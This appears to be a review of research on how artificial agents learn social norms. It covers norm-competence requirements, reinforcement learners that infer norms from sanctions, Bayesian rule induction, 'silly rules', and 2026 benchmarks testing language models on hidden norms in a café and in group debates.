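Malle and Scheutz had argued since 2015 that robots need a "norm capacity". Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, included context-sensitive activation among the properties of the human version. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, turned such properties into a list of what a machine would have to do:

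- use the three kinds of norm differently in planning, so that obligations create goals, permissions affirm them and prohibitions stop their pursuit;
- recognise its context and activate the norms that belong to it;
- estimate how many people in the community follow each norm;
- estimate how strongly people demand compliance, on a scale that runs, for prohibitions, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden";
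- when norms conflict, choose the action that breaks the least strongly demanded ones;
- store norms in a network that links those which tend to apply together.

The third and fourth items separate habits, such as taking milk in coffee, from norms, such as queueing for it. The paper also suggests that people acting against their own preferences can be a clue to a norm, even when no sanction is seen. On a hot day at the beach, people queue for ice cream although everybody would rather be served at once, so queueing probably reflects a norm, whereas eating the ice cream is simply what they want to do. Oren and Meneguzzi's plan recogniser could not use this clue because it did not take people's preferences into account.

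The 2019 paper describes two ways an agent can activate the norms of its context. The agent can collect features of its surroundings until one context is clearly the most likely, then activate all of that context's norms. Or it can let each feature activate its own norms, without deciding what kind of place it is in. For example, a person giving a speech activates the norm of keeping quiet.

The second route handles overlapping contexts better. At a birthday party in a library, an agent on the first route has to choose between "party" and "library". For an agent on the second route, the cake and the bookshelves each activate norms, and the agent settles conflicts according to how strongly each norm is demanded. But a single feature can mislead the agent, since people do not have to whisper in a living room that has a bookshelf.

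Norms can also help an agent identify the context. If everyone in a room is whispering, the room is more likely to be a library than a café, and the agent can then check whether people follow other library norms. Bayesian odds would suit this comparison well, but the 2019 paper describes it only in words and tests neither route.

It also judged the machines of the time incapable of sophisticated scene understanding. It recommended that designers use robots only in places with few contexts, such as a nursing home, and give each robot a starting set of norms to update. Machine vision has improved a great deal since then, but supplying norms by hand is still laborious. Alcaraz notes that it can be even harder to find the reasons that suspend a norm in a given context, and the further reasons that bring it back into force.

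### Kinds of actor

Norms also depend on who is acting. Malle, Bello and Scheutz observe that an agent that learned norms from classroom behaviour without distinguishing roles would conclude that the teacher was breaking them. Malle and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2021 experiments by telling participants their role, such as farm worker, before each picture.

Christopher Frantz and colleagues, including Savarimuthu and Martin Purvis from the Otago group, tied norms to kinds of actor in *Modelling Dynamic Normative Understanding in Agent Societies* (2014). Their agents group others by visible attributes, build a stereotype of how each group behaves, and apply it to strangers of the same kind.

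The agents store what they learn in a format based on the "grammar of institutions", which the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published in 1995. It divides a rule into five parts. Take the rule "Agents who sell goods for a merchant must hand over the profit when they return, or else the merchant must dismiss them":

| Part | Main rule | Rule nested in "or else" |
|---|---|---|
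| Attributes (who) | agents who sell goods for a merchant | the merchant |
| Deontic (must, must not, may) | must | must |
| Aim (what) | hand over the profit | dismiss the agent |
| Conditions (when) | on returning | if the agent kept the profit |
| Or else | the nested rule | none stated |

Frantz and colleagues added nesting, which makes the sanction a rule of its own, with its own actor and conditions. This could help a newcomer tell sanctions from bullying. If merchants are the ones who dismiss cheats, a stranger who yells at people in hats does not fit the sanction in any rule the newcomer knows. A sanction can also have a further rule nested inside it, for example that other merchants shun one who keeps employing a cheat.

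The group demonstrated the approach in a simulation inspired by medieval long-distance trade, in which traders rely on others to sell their goods and may be cheated. Stereotypes are useful there because traders often have to deal with strangers. Suppose a trader has seen 20 coastal traders, 16 of whom handed over the profit, and 10 inland traders, 3 of whom did. It would give a coastal stranger an 80% chance of being honest and an inland stranger a 30% chance.

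Those percentages describe conduct but do not show whether inland traders are allowed to keep the profit. To find out, the trader has to see whom merchants dismiss for cheating. If they dismiss inland and coastal cheats alike, the same norm applies to both groups and one group breaks it more often. If they dismiss only coastal cheats, the norm may apply only to coastal traders.

Conflicting cues are a problem here too. A stranger with an inland accent and a coastal guild's badge fits both stereotypes, which predict 30% and 80%. The trader could consider only others who have both attributes, but may have met none. Six yes-or-no attributes produce 64 kinds of actor, more than twice the number of traders in the example. Somebody also has to decide which attributes the agent can see and compare, much as somebody had to tell the Otago agents to measure the distance to a bin.

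### Which library?

Distinguishing between kinds of actor could help an agent that moves between societies. If an American tourist in New Zealand scolds a diner for not tipping, an agent that knew how American visitors behave could discount the scolding as evidence of a local norm. It would need to know that it was in New Zealand and to see some sign of where the tourist came from.

A context label such as "library" does not supply that second piece of knowledge. An agent that had learned about libraries in one country would recognise the bookshelves in a library abroad and apply the first country's norms. Malle and colleagues include the community in their definition of a norm, but their experiments varied the scene rather than the community.

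The belief ranges would at least adapt quickly. With a weight of 0.1 for each new answer, evidence from the first country would make up less than a tenth of the estimate after 22 answers. But an agent that overwrote its old estimates this way would have to learn the first country's norms again when it went home. Norms can also change as agents enter and leave a society, which *Learning Context-Sensitive Norms under Uncertainty* (Sarathy, 2019) gives as a reason to learn them rather than fix them in advance.

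The format offers a better solution because a norm can have several context conditions. An agent could keep one range for talking in a library in the first country and another for the second, provided it was told which country it was in.

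## Learning shared norms alongside other learning agents (2019–2024)

In most earlier studies, the library visitors, drivers and robots behaved the same way whatever the newcomer came to believe about them. When every agent is learning at once, one agent's beliefs can change how the others behave. For example, a restaurant might open in a town where nobody knows whether to tip. One customer happens to see two others tip, concludes that tipping is required, and starts to scowl at people who don't. The others notice the scowls and begin to tip. A month later the customer's conclusion, which was wrong at first, has become true, partly because the customer acted on it.

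Similarly, in the Otago park simulations, agents that had inferred the prohibition on littering confirmed it to others. But the punishers had fixed dislikes, so the evidence always concerned the same few acts. In later studies, the punishers were also learning.

Many of these studies used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. It starts by acting at random, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward in the long run. Shoham and Tennenholtz's drivers used a very simple form of it, adding up the rewards they had received for driving on each side of the road. In the newer studies, each agent has its own neural network, which takes in the pixels of a small game world and outputs moves such as "turn left" or "step forward". The network has no built-in concept of a norm, so a punishment affects the agent only as a loss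 of reward.

### Predicting what the group will punish

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave each agent a second network to represent what its group disapproves of, a design they called the Classifier Norm Model. Agents can zap each other with a short-range beam. When an agent has another in range, zapping it counts as disapproval and not zapping it counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of all these occasions, wherever they happened, including what the potential zapper saw and whether it fired.

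The model then works in three steps:

1. Each agent trains its second network, the classifier, to predict from a single picture whether a zap will follow.
2. When the agent itself zaps someone, it gets a bonus if its classifier gave disapproval a probability of at least 50%, and a penalty if the probability was lower. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice the bonus.
3. The agent learns by trial and error to maximise its game rewards plus these bonuses and penalties.

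Agents get no bonus for complying. They learn to comply because being zapped hurts.

Unlike the Otago algorithm for prohibitions, the classifier also learns from acts that nobody punished. But it treats every zap as disapproval, even though agents also zap rivals to get at food. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the classifiers at first learned something like "zap an agent if it might compete with you over a visible berry". If enough agents in the group bully rivals this way, the bonus comes to reward bullying.

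The researchers tested the model in two games. In the first, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant them in another colour. A colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone gains if the group settles on one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. In the second game, apples grow only if agents clean up one of two kinds of pollution more than the other.

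In both games, an agent takes on the colour of its latest work and turns grey after eating. The classifier can therefore recognise from a single picture which agents have done no work recently, whereas the customer who left without tipping showed no visible sign of having done so.

Vinitsky and colleagues compared these groups with groups that used the same learning algorithm without the classifier's bonuses. In the berry game, the classifier groups covered an average of more than half the field with one colour and earned more in total, even after losses from punishments. In the pollution game, they settled on one kind of pollution to clean and also earned more. The classifier groups did not zap less than the other groups, so the gain must have come from whom they zapped.

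Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. On an all-blue field, every berry is worth 1 to everybody, while on an all-red field it is worth 2 to half the agents and 1 to the rest. If a group happens to plant a lot of blue early on and punishes those who don't plant, the classifiers learn to classify blue as approved, and the bonuses then reinforce the pattern.

The classifiers soon predicted zaps accurately, but this is weaker evidence of norm identification than it would be for a newcomer to an established society. The bonuses reward agents for zapping where their classifiers predict a zap, so the predictions are partly self-fulfilling. Agents that share a prediction can coordinate well on it whether or not any of them held the norm beforehand.

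The researchers also had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When the classifiers kept learning in the pollution game, the group's total reward rose sharply and then fell. This may be because a classifier gets no new examples of a punished behavior once agents stop doing it, and so loses the ability to recognize it as forbidden. The Otago agents had the same problem when they deleted a norm that everyone had begun to obey.

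### Local customs

Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that databases of sanctions could help machines adapt to local customs, such as driving habits. Before arriving in a city, a self-driving car could learn from recorded honks what annoys drivers there.

They did not test this, and their agents would have trouble doing it. A classifier that has stopped learning cannot pick up a second city's customs. One that is still learning receives a picture of each scene with no label for the city, so it will mix the two cities' customs if drivers in one honk at cars that stop for pedestrians and drivers in the other honk at cars that don't. To keep the customs separate, the database would have to record where each honk happened, and the car would have to know where it was.

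Like the Otago algorithms, the model assumes that agents can recognise a sanction, although drivers sometimes honk only as a warning. Public records of sanctions helped agents in the pollution game, where those that saw every zap did better than those that learned only from the zaps they saw themselves. Both groups did better than agents without the classifier's bonuses.

### Assuming that the others share a norm

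In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan describe agents that learn norms without seeing any sanctions. Each agent assumes that the others pursue their own interests within a shared set of norms, so it treats another agent passing up an easy gain as evidence of a norm.

The agents live in a world with apples, a river that gets dirty and patches of private territory. Each looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". One prohibition is against stepping onto a square with apples in somebody else's territory. One obligation requires a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted to clean it within 20 steps. This rule includes a deadline, which the Otago auction example lacked, so an observer knows when it can count the obligation as broken.

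An agent considers 68 possible rules and updates its belief in each one separately:

P(rule | action) ∝ P(action | rule) × P(rule)

P(action | rule) ∝ exp(Q)

- P(rule) is the agent's belief in the rule before it sees the action.
- Q is the total reward that the other agent could expect after the action if it counted breaking the rule as a cost.

Suppose an agent stands beside an apple in foreign territory and can take it or walk past. An apple is worth 1 and breaking a rule costs 1. Leaving out later rewards and the small cost of moving, the observer calculates:

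| Action | Q without the rule | Probability | Q with the rule | Probability | Effect on the odds of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the apple | 1 | 73% | 0 | 50% | × 0.68 |
| Walk past | 0 | 27% | 0 | 50% | × 1.86 |

The observer starts with a 5% belief in each rule and complies with a rule once that belief reaches 95%. In this example, it would have to see agents walk past ten such apples in a row to reach that level. If the apple were worth nothing to them, walking past it would be less surprising and therefore weaker evidence for the rule, so the observer has to know what others want.

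It also assumes that the other agents already know the norms for certain. This is false when all the agents are still learning, because an agent that walks past an apple may only be acting on a guess. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan accept the error because the assumption means each agent doesn't have to work out what every other agent believes about the norms.

### Newcomers and beginners

The researchers first placed one newcomer among three agents that already followed the norms. They measured recall, the share of the real norms that the newcomer found, and precision, the share of the norms it believed in that were real:

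| Steps observed | Five norms in force: precision / recall | One norm in force: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 47% / 25% | 15% / 9% |
| 150 | 43% / 57% | 8% / 40% |
| 225 | 34% / 79% | 6% / 54% |
| 300 | 32% / 83% | 6% / 57% |

The newcomer found most of the norms in 300 steps, while reinforcement learners need millions of steps. The comparison favors the newcomer because it started with a list of possible rules and a model of how the world works, whereas the reinforcement learners started with only pixels.

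More observation made precision worse. These averages imply that the newcomer ended up with about four real norms and nine false ones when five norms were in force, and also about nine false ones when only one was. For example, it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty and so the newcomer never saw anyone move in those conditions. It also accepted overlapping rules, such as the same rule with limits of 30% and 40%, because it updated each one separately.

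After 300 steps, the newcomer's average belief that farmers had a duty to pay cleaners was only 40%. Farmers had to catch up with a cleaner to pay, and they often failed. The newcomer treated these failures as evidence against the duty, whereas a person would probably have noticed that the farmers were trying to pay.

In another experiment, three agents learned together with no established norms to find. Each began by giving every rule the same 5% chance, so they did not start with rival norms, although the paper presents the experiment as evidence that groups can converge even if their members begin with different beliefs. From time to time, an agent drew a set of rules according to its current beliefs and followed them for 15 steps. The first draw would contain three or four of the 68 rules on average. When the other agents saw it apparently making a sacrifice, they raised their belief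 in the rule behind it and became more likely to try that rule themselves.

By the end, all three agents agreed on certain norms without any punishment. They had developed these norms from each other's guesses, much as the restaurant customers did. It helped that the designers had given them a preference for following whatever norms they believed in.

Some norms also outlived the agents that held them. When old agents died and beginners replaced them, a prohibition on picking too many apples survived even with lifespans of 50 steps, while obligations tended to disappear even with lifespans of 600 steps. A beginner could learn a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner, and agents often changed their rules and abandoned a duty halfway through.

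### Rules that help nobody

Many of the norms that the three beginners agreed on were useless. Apparently, in six of the 13 runs, they came to believe that moving while facing east was forbidden. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield had called such norms "silly rules" in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) and argued that they can be good for a society. A rule is silly in this sense if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. A dress code is an example, while a speed limit is an "important" rule because it makes other people safer.

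The main example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend hours a day making arrows, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. A machine that learned to make arrows by copying only the steps that help an arrow fly would break Awá norms.

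In the researchers' model, all members of a group know the rules but not how many members will punish violations. In each interaction, one member has a chance to break a rule against a victim while a bystander watches, and complies only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise; if the rule is silly, the victim's payoff doesn't change. Punishers give up a small amount of payoff in each interaction to show that they are punishers. Members can leave the group at any point, and, leaving aside that small loss, staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers.

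Silly rules let members learn at little risk whether others punish violations. Suppose an agent's experience amounts to 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, so it expects 60% of bystanders to punish. If the next bystander does nothing, the agent's estimate falls to 1.2 / 3, or 40%, and it may leave a group worth staying in. If nine out of ten interactions concern silly rules, the agent will usually see several more bystanders before it risks anything.

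The researchers simulated 1,000 groups of 100 agents for each setting:

| Situation | Effect of many cheap silly rules |
|---|---|
| 60% are punishers, and members are fairly sure of it | Groups shrink and collapse more often |
| 60% are punishers, but members have become unsure | More groups survive |
| Only 40% are punishers, and members are unsure | Groups break up sooner, as they should |

In the second situation, about three-quarters of the groups with the most silly rules lasted 250 rounds, with around 50 members left on average. Silly rules are therefore useful only while members are unsure whether rules will be enforced, and they are a burden if members lose much by showing support for them.

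A newcomer that has read a list of rules may have the same doubt about whether anyone enforces them. It could find out sooner by watching how people react to small breaches of etiquette than by waiting for a theft. But the model gives each member one general tendency to punish, so the newcomer would draw the wrong conclusion in a society that is strict about dress and lax about speeding.

### Practice in punishing

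In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found another benefit of silly rules when agents have to learn how to punish. Eight agents at a time collect berries worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, when it reduces the value of every further berry to 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries and can't easily tell which one poisoned it.

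In some groups, the poisonous berry is taboo. If an agent eats one, the other agents see it change colour, but it cannot see the change itself. An agent gains 15 points for punishing a marked agent, which loses 35, but loses 20 points for punishing an unmarked one. In other groups, both the poisonous berry and a harmless one are taboo.

Agents learned to avoid the poison only when it was taboo, and they learned faster with an extra, pointless taboo. For a while in the middle of training, groups with the extra taboo also earned more in total, despite the additional punishments. The advantage did not last, probably because a pointless rule continues to reduce rewards after everyone has learned to punish.

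Köster and colleagues explain that chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry that agent has eaten. Two taboos therefore give agents more practice at punishing than one, and once punishment is quick and reliable, others can learn what to avoid. To check this, the researchers took agents out of training and put each one alone in a room with a marked agent. Agents from groups with the extra taboo were quicker to punish it.

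An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), varied the conditions. The benefit of a silly rule tended to be larger with more agents, more kinds of berry or a slower poison, though it did not rise steadily with any of these. The experiment therefore shows that a silly rule can help, but not that societies in general would benefit from more of them.

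These agents could enforce a norm without identifying it, because the game marked the offenders for them. Vinitsky and colleagues replaced the fixed marking scheme with a learned classifier. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then showed how silly norms could arise without a designer. More recently, researchers have used arbitrary norms mainly to test language models, as in Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, and *NormGym* (2026), because a model cannot already know a newly invented norm.

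### When there are two sets of norms

All of these studies assume that a group has one set of norms. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* explicitly assumes that every individual in the group applies the same sanctioning scheme. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a group by its common rules, and the Classifier Norm Model treats every zap as evidence of one pattern. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents look for norms that everyone nearly always follows.

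Suppose instead that two societies share the berry field. Members of society A zap agents that plant green, members of society B zap agents that plant red, and neither minds blue. Each side fires on 80% of its opportunities, and both sides meet every kind of planter equally often. In training, the classifier gives zapped and unzapped cases equal total weight, so it would learn the following from 100 encounters with each kind of planter:

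| Planter | Zapped | Not zapped | Classifier's probability of disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 40 | 60 | 65% |
| Green | 40 | 60 | 65% |
| Blue | 0 | 100 | 0% |

The classifier would treat both red and green as forbidden. An agent that pooled its records from two of the Otago parks could make the same mistake, but it would affect only that agent. With the classifier, every agent would earn a bonus for zapping anyone who planted red or green, including members of its own society. The two norms could merge into one that neither society had held, and everyone might end up planting blue. The classifier could avoid this only if the pictures showed which society the agent with the beam belonged to.

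Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents would also tend to extend one group's norm to everybody. In the apple example, suppose half the agents always walk past the apple and half always take it. Without a rule, the observer expects 73% to take it, so each agent that walks past multiplies the odds of the rule by 1.86, and each that takes it multiplies them by 0.68. Together, each pair of observations multiplies the odds by about 1.27. After about 50 observations, the observer would conclude that the rule binds everyone, although half the population has never followed it. Their rule language lets obligations depend on how an agent looks, so an observer could learn that only cleaners must clean. It could also learn separate obligations for two societies whose members looked different, but none of the 31 prohibitions on the list has such a condition.

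Two established societies would not necessarily converge either. The experienced agents in the newcomer experiment gave their norms a probability of 1, which no evidence can change under Bayes' rule, so two such groups with opposite norms would never agree. Learners with weaker beliefs might adopt one set of norms, both or neither, and the experiments do not show which.

Silly rules might help an agent tell societies apart. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that important rules probably differ between places only for some reason, whereas silly rules can differ for any reason or none. A traveller can therefore expect a rule against dangerous driving almost anywhere but should not expect the same dress code, which makes the dress code a better clue to where the traveller is. If two familiar societies both punish theft but only one requires people to cover their heads, watching passers-by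 for a few minutes could be enough to tell which society the traveller is in.

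## Testing language models as newcomers under hidden norms (2024–2026)

Language models are trained on huge collections of human writing, which mention tipping, queueing and keeping quiet in libraries many times. If a model leaves a tip in a simulated American restaurant, an observer cannot tell whether it identified the norm there or learned it in training. This question did not arise with older algorithms, which had only what their designers gave them and what they observed.

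Remembered norms are useful, but they do not cover unwritten customs. *NormGym* gives the hypothetical example of a robot on its first day in a care home. The staff have unwritten expectations about where to walk, when to change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks, and the robot has to work them out from how people behave and react. In 2026, researchers tested whether language models can do this by giving them newly invented silly rules.

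### Fifty hidden norms in a café

In NormGym, a newcomer enters a simulated café with five to nine other agents. On each step it can move one cell or wait. It has to reach a place such as the counter or a chair, and then leave. One hidden norm is in force, from a library of 50:

| Family | Norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Everyone must leave through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on three turns in a row |
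| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes one step left from the counter, then straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts sit top left, green bottom left and blue bottom right |

An agent can always break the norm, but it is then marked for one step with a red X visible to everyone. It also loses 20 points, as much as it can earn by completing the whole task. During the learning phase, one of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can also see another agent being sanctioned.

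The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each step it writes down what it believes the norm to be and how confident it is. The designers then freeze this belief and test the newcomer in six new episodes, three in the café and three in another place, such as a bank or a library. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it completes the task without a single violation:

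| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms, café | All norms, other places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
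| Best human results | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Four small open models scored between 0% and 4%. The tasks themselves were easy for the large models, and Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals in the café. GPT-5.6 Sol could also follow most norms once it knew them, so it failed mostly because it had not identified the norm. The scores apply only to the versions tested, and newer models may do better.

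The 88.0% human figure counts only the best result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. The figure shows that people can learn these norms, which is what the designers wanted to check, but an average person may well do worse.

The designers also trained a separate reinforcement learner for each norm, for a million steps each. Without penalties, these learners reached nearly all their goals in the café. With penalties for violations and collisions, the better of two designs completed the task without a violation in only 12.7% of episodes. Both designs waited on about 55% of steps and never moved in a fifth of the episodes. They had apparently learned that moving led to penalties, and an agent can learn little more than that from penalties if it cannot work out what caused them.

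### Other people's mistakes

The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then barely improved, although the models kept breaking norms and seeing red Xs. Beliefs became more accurate mainly after the newcomer's own violations, less so after someone else's, and barely changed after others complied. Human participants mostly reported relying on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

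In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a norm against moving within six cells of anyone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a sanction, but it kept the belief until one of its own moves earned a red X. Its memory covered the last ten steps, which at that rate contained about 30 moves that contradicted the belief, so forgetting does not explain this. NormGym marks every violation with a red X, so a single unpunished move was enough to rule the norm out. The Bayesian newcomer of 2016, which allowed for missed violations, would have divided the odds of such a norm by about 50 after each unpunished move.

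The design may partly explain the difference between the newcomer's own violations and other agents'. According to the appendix, a red X on another agent appears in the picture for one step. When the newcomer receives one, the prompt also reports it in words, and the newcomer's memory records it. A fairer comparison would report both in the same way. The difference in reporting would not explain why the models learned so little from compliance, since the prompt listed everyone's positions at every step.

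The models also inferred norms that did not exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% were spurious and another 29% only restated its instructions. In one case it correctly described a queue that bends left, but also invented a required exit route and several off-limits areas. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer also inferred nonexistent norms. NormGym's main score largely misses this kind of error, because avoiding a harmless corner of the café doesn't lower a newcomer's score unless it has to go there.

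Training did not help much. The designers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm raised its score on that exercise from 53.4% to 79.9%, but its success as a newcomer stayed at zero. Training it on both judging and acting raised success to 13.7%, but it still hardly revised its beliefs after seeing what others did. Learning to answer questions about a norm had done little to help it notice evidence of one while it was trying to reach a chair.

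### A group that answers only those who comply

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn and colleagues used a vaguer sanction than a red X, which shows exactly who broke the norm and when. Their newcomer joins two other language models that discuss difficult exam questions, and it can improve its answers by reading their reasoning. The group has a hidden norm about how to write, such as including a smiley, starting with "Great question!" or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". The others share their reasoning if the newcomer's last message followed the norm, and otherwise reply only "No response."

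The newcomer was Gemma-3 4B and the two members were GPT-5-nano, all small models. Across 50 questions, the newcomer first watched the group, then gradually took part more. A newcomer whose only memory was of its last ten debates mostly failed to follow the norms, even when it was the much stronger Claude Sonnet, and its share of correct answers stayed below 30%.

The researchers then added a "normative module", a component that edits the newcomer's message before the group sees it. They tried four designs:

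| Module | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to resemble those in the group's past conversations |
| Infer + Edit | Writes down the norm in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit |
| Contrastive | Compares members' messages with newcomer messages that got no help, and looks for the difference |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes the norm to be and how strongly that member enforces it |

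The modules helped considerably, though results depended on the model that ran them. With Gemma 4 31B, messages followed the norm 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 35.8% for Qwen3 8B and 34.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Norms that required a small insertion were the easiest, at 60.8%, while those that required using a word an exact number of times were much harder, at 17.2%. Results also differed between norms with the same logic. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed a norm of beginning messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62.0% of the time, but followed the same norm with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time.

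Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory is not enough and that a newcomer needs a component dedicated to norms, but their comparison does not quite establish this. The prompt for the memory-only newcomer does not mention norms. It instructs the newcomer to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others will not engage, which could easily lead it to be more polite. The prompts for three of the four norm modules state that the group has a hidden norm, and two of these also suggest looking for required words or symbols. The prompt for the fourth, Direct Edit, instructs the model to copy the group's patterns. Some of the improvement may therefore come from telling the model what to look for. A memory-only newcomer told that a norm exists would be a better control.

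The Contrastive module is also flawed because its editing prompt allows only plain text with no special characters, which conflicts with every norm that requires an emoji. This may be why the module sometimes scored exactly zero.

Direct Edit, the only module that never attributes a norm to the group, did best overall, at 61.4%. It is more like the "social conformers" than the norm recognisers that Andrighetto and Cecconi compared. An agent can evidently fit in with a group without identifying its norms, at least while everything the group does is worth copying.

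### Norms and habits

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. For example, one member might write entirely in lower case when the norm was to include a smiley. The modules copied the habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best also copied the habits most. When the norm was to include a lightning symbol, one module inferred that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

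Copying everything is a reasonable policy for a newcomer that can't tell norms from habits, because an unnecessary star carries no penalty, while a missing lightning symbol brings silence. The researchers therefore made copying a disadvantage by limiting messages to 200 words and giving members long habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. The newcomer and its module were both told about the limit. With Gemma 4 31B, accuracy and norm-following each fell by more than half, whichever module it used. Young children do better in comparable experiments, copying fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

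*NormGym* reports a similar test with a milder result. For eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered, all the other agents were given an irrelevant habit, such as always using the same door. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight. On one of the others, it mistook the agents' habit of pausing after every move for a rule about queueing and right of way. The two studies differ in both model strength and feedback, so they do not show which matters more. GPT-5.6 Sol is far stronger than the models that ran the modules, and *NormGym*'s red X marks the offending move, whereas "No response." in *Reading the Room* could refer to any feature of a message. Within *Reading the Room*, at least, using a stronger model did not stop the copying.

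The Otago algorithm for obligations could also confuse habits with norms, but its agent could then ask a neighbour. A debater who breaks the norm gets no answer to anything, and NormGym's agents can only move and wait. Neither test lets a language model ask a question, although an honest member could have ruled out "velmish" in one reply. This omission is odd, because asking is the one method of norm identification at which a language model should easily beat its predecessors.

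### A sanction as information

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) model people as minds resembling language models and explain how such minds could handle norms. In their theory, an actor decides what to do by completing a pattern. It asks itself what kind of situation it is in, what kind of person it is, and what such a person does in such a situation. The answers depend on what it has absorbed over time, which corresponds to a model's training, and on what it currently remembers, which corresponds to the model's prompt.

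In this theory, a sanction is information that changes which action an actor expects to be appropriate, whereas for reinforcement learners it is a loss of reward. Suppose an actor in a restaurant would probably leave without tipping, but then sees a waiter shout at a customer who did that. If the actor would now probably tip, the shout has worked as a sanction on it, even though it lost nothing and was not the target. Leibo and colleagues give the example of remarking to a friend that the prime minister has behaved inappropriately. The prime minister never hears the remark, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave.

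This fits the newcomer's problem much better than reward does, since most of what a newcomer sees happens to other people. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers will adopt a population's existing norms by observing sanctions, but do not test this. NormGym comes close to testing it, and the models it covered learned least from the events that should matter most on this account. The copying in *Reading the Room* fits the theory better, because an actor that completes patterns will reproduce whatever it has often seen others do, whether or not anyone enforces it. The theory calls such behaviour a convention.

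The theory also suggests that a language model could have difficulty moving between societies. Norms that an actor has absorbed through long repetition tend to override those it can state explicitly, and they change slowly. A model that has absorbed American tipping from its training might therefore go on tipping in New Zealand even after reading that nobody there does. Leibo and colleagues allow for conventions that hold only within a family or another small group. In their theory, the actor first asks what kind of situation it is in, and at that step it would have to notice that it had changed societies. They do not explain how it would notice if restaurants in the two societies looked alike.

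### Norms among language models

If a newcomer's hosts are language models, they may have no norms to identify. The hosts in NormGym and *Reading the Room* followed norms because the researchers had programmed or told them to. Language models given no norms often settle on a common behaviour, but Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) object in *Behavior is Not Enough* that this could be imitation or strategy rather than norm-following. The EMIL researchers had made much the same objection to earlier simulations.

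Muralidharan and colleagues had 12 agents play a game in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, an agent receives 10 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared fund. The game multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group. A contributed token therefore returns only 0.4 to its owner, but if everyone contributes everything, each agent ends up with 16 tokens instead of 10. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what contribution was socially acceptable.

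The agents came to agree on what contribution was typical and, to a lesser extent, on what was acceptable. When they could talk before contributing, the spread of their answers about acceptable contributions fell from about 1.0 token in the first three rounds to 0.3 in the last three. For each token by which an agent's contribution fell short of what it called acceptable, it contributed about 0.2 tokens more in the next round, after controlling for its view of what was typical. GPT-4o-mini showed no such effect. In another test, the researchers replaced a third of the agents in round 20 with ones that considered half the usual contribution acceptable. Within five rounds, the replacements had almost entirely adopted the group's standard.

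This is some evidence of shared expectations, which a norm requires and a habit does not. But the questions helped to create what they measured. The researchers fed each agent's answers back into its later prompts, and asking the questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens with all four models. An agent that moves towards a figure in its own prompt may only be staying consistent with its earlier answer. Each agent also reported its own view of what was acceptable, not what it thought the others expected of it. The models in the main experiments, such as Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, were small and old by 2026, so the study does not show whether stronger models form norms without prompting.

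### Whose rulings count?

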